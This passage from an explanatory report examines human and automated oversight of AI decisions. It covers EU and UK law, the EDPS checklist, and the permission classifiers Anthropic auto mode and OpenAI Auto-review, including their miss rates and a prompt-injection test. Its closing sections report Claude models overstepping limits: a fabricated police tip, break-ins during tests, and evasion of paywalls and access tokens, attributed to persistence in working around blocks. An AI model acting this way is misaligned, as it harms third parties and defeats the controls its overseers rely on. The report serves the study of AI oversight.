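- 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore put off compliance for years by keeping an old scoring system. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The same regulation also softened a general duty to train staff in AI, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

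Complying fully with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a lender whose overseers are trained and authorised could still fall under Article 22 if the credit score decides the outcome, as in the SCHUFA case.

### Can the law make people aware of their own bias?

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time an EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and they argue that the duty will be hard to enforce.

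Awareness is a state of mind, so a court would have to infer its absence from what a reviewer did. One wrong decision is rarely enough evidence, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Showing a pattern takes many decisions or an experiment, and an experiment that recreates the reviewer's working conditions would usually be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings the reviewer received and the time stamps on the decisions.

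A court also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example of a hiring system whose provider requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the ratio is:

30% ÷ 40% = 75%

The system fails the provider's test, but a reviewer might still judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, and the test means little with numbers this small, since inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%.

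The duty also explicitly falls only on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which affect automation bias too. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. They also worry that providers will treat a notice in the manual as enough to meet the requirement. In the European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals, the warning had no visible effect.

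Laux and Ruschemeier would rather have technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers have to use measures that work. But a provider that wants to avoid blame could then encourage reviewers to override too often. This would harm the deployer and people who lose out when a reviewer overturns a correct decision. The bail judges' record makes this a serious concern.

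Proof is easier if an organisation has already tested its reviewers with seeded errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

### The Supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor published a much more detailed description of structured review in May 2026. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. EDPS did not design it for formal compliance assessments, and it does not settle when the law requires human oversight. Its most concrete items go well beyond the AI Act:

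| Feature | What the checklist asks for | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | A maximum quota per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions | Deployers must give overseers the "necessary support" |
| Second reviewer | More than one person independently checks decisions with legal or other serious effects, with a documented way to resolve disagreements | Two people must verify a match, but only in remote biometric identification |
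| Overrides | The organisation records and analyses every override | Systems must log events, but not explicitly a reviewer's reasons |
| Planted anomalies | Regular tests that measure how accurately and quickly operators respond | No explicit duty |
| Sampled logs | Auditors examine a set share, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes | Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but need not sample them |
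| Halting the system | Operators can stop the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without fear of reprisal | Overseers must be able to stop the system, and deployers must suspend it if it seems dangerous |

Staff at Knight Capital could have benefited from the authority in the last row. The checklist also calls for investigating root causes after a failure, under a heading that rules out "scapegoating". That should make moral crumple zones less likely.

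Experiments give some support to independent second reviewers and planted errors, but there is less evidence for many of the other items. The checklist also includes few numbers, so an insurer could meet the workload quota item with a limit of 60,000 claims a month, the number that one Cigna doctor denied. It contains almost nothing about which cases should reach a person, although that limited the catch rate most in the lending example.

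If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the EDPS considers it unfit for use until someone has fixed it. Frequent overrides are therefore a reason to examine the software as well as the reviewers.

### Britain's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Organisations can now make significant decisions this way in most cases, provided they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information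 about health or ethnicity.

The change gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person makes their decisions. An EU lender that admits its software decides alone needs one of the three exceptions, while a British lender can admit this and provide the safeguards. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the same choice for employers, who can either accept that their decisions are automated or make the human involvement meaningful.

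Human intervention still mainly helps the people who ask for it, which is why Green objects to review on request. Companies also still have an incentive to use a token reviewer, because it would save them the cost of the safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's powers on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance does not appear to be final. In July the ICO's list of guidance in development gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date, and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming".

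Under the draft, human involvement must be active, and reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. Designing a system does not count as involvement, because it happens before any real decision. If the final version keeps this position, writing an agent's rules in advance, as Baum and colleagues propose, will not count as involvement in the agent's later decisions.

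The ICO also excludes systems that only apply rules people have already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, because it does not regard the result as a "decision". This exclusion could be hard to apply. Robodebt's income averaging was also a fixed rule that people had written, and it would be odd if the law did not cover the resulting debts for that reason.

### What the regulator found among employers

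Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Many said their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools themselves were making decisions with significant effects on candidates, Inside Privacy reports. It concluded that employers may need more safeguards.

An employer can make this mistake in good faith. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications. She makes a real decision about those 50, but the tool has already rejected the other 450, and she never sees any good candidates among them.

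The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. Those confident in their practices were perhaps more likely to agree, in which case the problem could be worse elsewhere. Some had good practices, such as showing hiring managers only the relevant information about each candidate. The ICO also wants employers to monitor their tools for bias, including through monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

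These findings cast doubt on figures in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact. In 2024 only 1% of UK businesses that handled digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, compared with 10% of large firms. The ICO notes that many businesses call their systems "decision support" and infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. But its own evidence from recruitment suggests that some of them may be making automated decisions. The assessment also cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, as were the developers' claims that they read permission prompts carefully.

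AI agents will make it harder to say which decisions a person took part in, because one agent may take dozens of steps between human approvals. On 8 October 2026 the British regulator asked developers and users of agents how they handle automated decisions, accountability and other data protection questions. Responses were due by 20 November and will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The regulator will take that code into account when it enforces the law.

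## How are companies changing the way people check AI agents?

Any code of practice for AI agents will have to keep up with the companies that make them, because they are changing when people check an agent's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Software now makes most of those decisions. A person can still check a coding agent at four points:

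| Point | What the person checks | What she can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent intends to do, before it starts | Risky steps that the agent chooses later |
| Action | One command or edit, before it runs | How the command fits into the whole task |
| Pull request | The finished change to the code, before it joins the main version | Harm the agent did along the way, such as deleting a remote file |
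| Deployment | The change as it goes live | Faults that appear only with real users |

Software can also help at the later points. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* describes how its coding agent, Codex, can look for new bugs and missing tests before a person decides whether to accept a pull request. This could save the reviewer time, but she then reads the code knowing that software has already checked it. In the circuit-board experiment, students in a similar position missed more defects than students working alone.

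### How Anthropic's auto mode works

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, and enterprise customers got more time to review the change. In October the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, sets out the steps:

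1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.
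4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. It can also ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. If the agent is running with no user present, the program ends.

The classifier applies more than 20 default rules. Some cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, and others cover weakening security, for example by turning off logs. It also blocks attempts to deploy code to live systems or add it directly to the main version. These last rules protect later human checks, because an agent that could add code directly would bypass the pull request.

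The classifier's decision depends largely on whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and Claude tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer, so the classifier would block the deletion. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a misleading explanation can't affect its decision as it could affect a person who relies on the agent's own summary.

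Consent is also the classifier's most common source of error. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user knows what she meant by "clean up", so it makes sense to ask her when an action is clearly dangerous and her consent is doubtful.

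Asking more often also interrupts more ordinary work, though. The first pass alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, which would have meant 850 interruptions. The second pass reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 interruptions, but let more of the dangerous actions through.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a session. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, found that about 10% of its sessions contained at least one block, and Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks. But suppose the 0.4% rate applied at Gusto and every action were harmless. The share of 26-action sessions with at least one block would be:

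1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

Gusto's figure could therefore consist mostly of false alarms. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to find out.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier using some of the harmful behaviour examples that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, invented to test it. Across all the examples, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the examples to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

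### Where people still check by hand

Anthropic's paid testers missed far more dangerous commands than the classifier did, but a careful user might do better than either. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and says it is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes ...". When it changed the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

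*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how people at three companies use auto mode but still check some of the work themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns it off when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but checks what Claude writes about colleagues' pull requests before posting it. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set it not to approve emails or messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they probably don't include anyone who regretted switching to auto mode.

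Kunsman's check is partly ad hoc because he has to notice that a task is risky and remember to change the setting. Magnussen's rule applies whether or not he is paying attention. An organisation that wants a person to approve every change to live systems would do better to write that into its settings than to rely on Anthropic's advice. Administrators can turn auto mode off or add actions that the classifier must never approve. Anthropic already includes sending secrets or code to outsiders among these actions, so a user who wants to do it has to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

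### What the flagged sessions can show

Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7, and 10 meant irreversible harm across a company. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

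Users had chosen their own mode, so this was not a randomised test. Both percentages also describe only flagged sessions, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Anthropic did not report what share of each mode's sessions it had flagged, and that could change the result. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of those in auto mode:

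| | Sessions | Flagged | Seriously harmful, as a share of flagged | Seriously harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 10,000 | 100 | 6.3% | About 6 |
| Auto mode | 10,000 | 300 | 2.4% | About 7 |

With these invented figures, auto mode would be no safer. If the systems had flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one.

Session length could also hide some of auto mode's advantage. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, so auto mode's advantage per action would be greater than its advantage per session.

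Anthropic controls the default setting, so it could run a much better test. It could give auto mode to a random half of new users for a few weeks and then grade a random sample of sessions from each half, whether or not its systems had flagged them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar system for Codex called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the internet. It has to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second agent can now answer these requests instead (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

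In one example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex carried out 9,280, or about 93%, in the sandbox without review by a person or another agent. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People therefore had to make three decisions instead of 720.

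OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, shows how the design differs from Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Everything except harmless or specifically allowed actions and edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewing software receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
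| When the agent must stop | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, while working on one request |

When Auto-review denies an action in Codex, the user can approve one more attempt, but that attempt also goes through Auto-review. The reviewing agent takes the user's approval into account, but can refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Such a policy protects an organisation from employees who approve things reflexively, but it could also block someone who knows of an exception the policy's writers didn't foresee.

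In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that OpenAI employees had approved. This shows that the system would rarely annoy users, but it is weak evidence of safety, because the employees may have approved requests without checking them. In invented cases where the agent went too far, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the dangerous actions. That is higher than the 83% for Anthropic's early classifier, but Anthropic used real incidents, which may have been harder to catch.

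In one test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs used the same attacks on both products, hiding malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, such as web pages. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. The same Claude models let through an average of only 0.09% with no permission checks, so most of the difference between the companies came from the models rather than the software reviewing them. Anthropic nevertheless presents the results as evidence for auto mode.

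Auto-review made a larger difference to its own model, reducing successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. These figures are also out of date because OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published them.

Like the lender's human reviewers, reviewing software can only catch what reaches it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for those risks. When the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox so that safe, common tasks need no review, rather than loosen the reviewer's policy.

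### Should people check plans instead of actions?

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which suggests that a company with limited human attention should direct more of it to plans. Sixty permission prompts at five seconds each take five minutes, which is enough time to read a plan properly. Users are also better able to judge a plan, because they know what they want built but may not know what a particular shell command does.

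However, the 39% does not show how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may reject safe plans and nobody has counted the dangerous ones they approve. Anthropic could measure this by placing a dangerous step in some plans, as it did with permission prompts.

A plan also can't include risks that arise later. Anthropic describes two tasks at the company in which Claude attempted something risky. In one, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, it was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions, but plans to "upload the report" or "set up billing access" would have looked fine.

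It therefore makes sense for people to review plans and finished code while software checks the steps in between and refers irreversible ones to a person. But if agents produce more code, reviewers have more to do. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, although these users may have been more productive anyway. Zhou left an agent running at 10 p.m. and found three new pull requests in the morning. Reviewers on GitHub had already become more likely to approve AI-written code as they saw more of it, so they may not be able to review much more code without becoming less careful.

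### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out or using their accounts. Rogelberg (2026) reported that the company then held a mandatory meeting about the outages.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) recounts that a briefing note for the Amazon meeting, seen by the *Financial Times*, described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features. The note also listed new uses of AI for which good safeguards did not yet fully exist. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a senior engineer would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level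 engineers.

Amazon denied introducing such a requirement. According to Wharton, it also said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty code written by AI. Amazon had also blamed earlier disruptions at its cloud business on "user error, not AI error", according to the software vendor Tessl.

The two accounts directly contradict each other on the sign-off rule, but less so on the cause. An "AI-assisted change" can go wrong even if the AI wrote no faulty code, for example if an engineer used sound code in the wrong place. If Amazon is right about the cause, a senior engineer who only inspected the code could have missed the problem. To catch it, she would have needed to ask what the engineer was trying to do and where the information came from.

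PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that a sign-off rule would add to the work of a much smaller staff, because Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. Even a modest rise in the number of changes could cause long delays. Suppose a senior engineer can review eight changes in an eight-hour day, and her team submits an average of six. Under a simple queueing model, she returns each change after an average of four working hours. If AI helps the team submit 25% more changes, or 7.5 a day, the average rises to 16 working hours, or two days.

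The senior engineer would also spend seven and a half hours a day reviewing, which would leave her almost no time to write code. Over the years she could lose some of the skill that made her a good reviewer. Her team would have a strong incentive to avoid the queue, perhaps by not mentioning that AI had helped.

A rule based on possible damage would probably work better than one based on who or what wrote the code. The briefing described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems or customers. Amazon could require senior approval for any change that might stop customers from paying, whether or not AI helped write it, and let a junior engineer approve a change to the colour of a button. Where most engineers use AI for most of their work, a rule for "AI-assisted" changes would cover nearly everything, so it would do little to focus senior engineers' attention.

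### A false murder tip

Permission checks and sign-offs can prevent harm only if someone sets them up before the agent acts. Otherwise, an organisation has to find the problem in its records afterwards.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages in an automated test when it came across a page with a tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

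Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. News reports say it told the police on 7 October, while its own account gives the 8th. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never passed on. The spam filter had limited the harm, but Anthropic had no way of knowing that during the 72 days it was unaware of the tip.

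Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the discovery came from a retrospective review that Anthropic had begun in July. A related investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how difficult such reviews can be. It concerns four security tests in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

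Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found three of these incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. In them, staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

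People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts themselves. At one minute each, that would take more than 150,000 hours, or about 85 years for one full-time employee. But the first search missed the fourth incident because it did not include that transcript, so a more careful reader would not have helped. Preparing for outside scrutiny itself also seems to have helped, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts before METR had examined them.

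Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and several other actions. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, a state agency charged for access to a database, and a model avoided the fee by using a token it had found through the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

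Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In many cases the task was ambiguous or impossible. This tendency is a problem for permission systems that tell an agent to find another way after a block, as auto mode and Auto-review do. The agent may find a safer way, or one that the reviewing software doesn't recognise as dangerous. Stopping after three blocks in a row limits repeated attempts, but it doesn't prevent harm if the software allows a dangerous second attempt.

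After finding these actions, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also began moving its internal agents to more tightly controlled systems and built software that blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the software, so the result doesn't show how well the software would catch new ones. A test with unfamiliar cases, like Apollo's, would be more convincing.

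Anthropic has also deployed a classifier that steps in when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly accesses the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which prompts a human check while the agent is still running. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, though, because that test was supposed to have internet access. Someone would also have had to decide beforehand to bar the model from submitting forms to strangers, or to have a person regularly read a list of the forms it had sent.

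Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for credible verification by outsiders. The police could not have provided that verification, because the tip in their records looked as if it came from a person.
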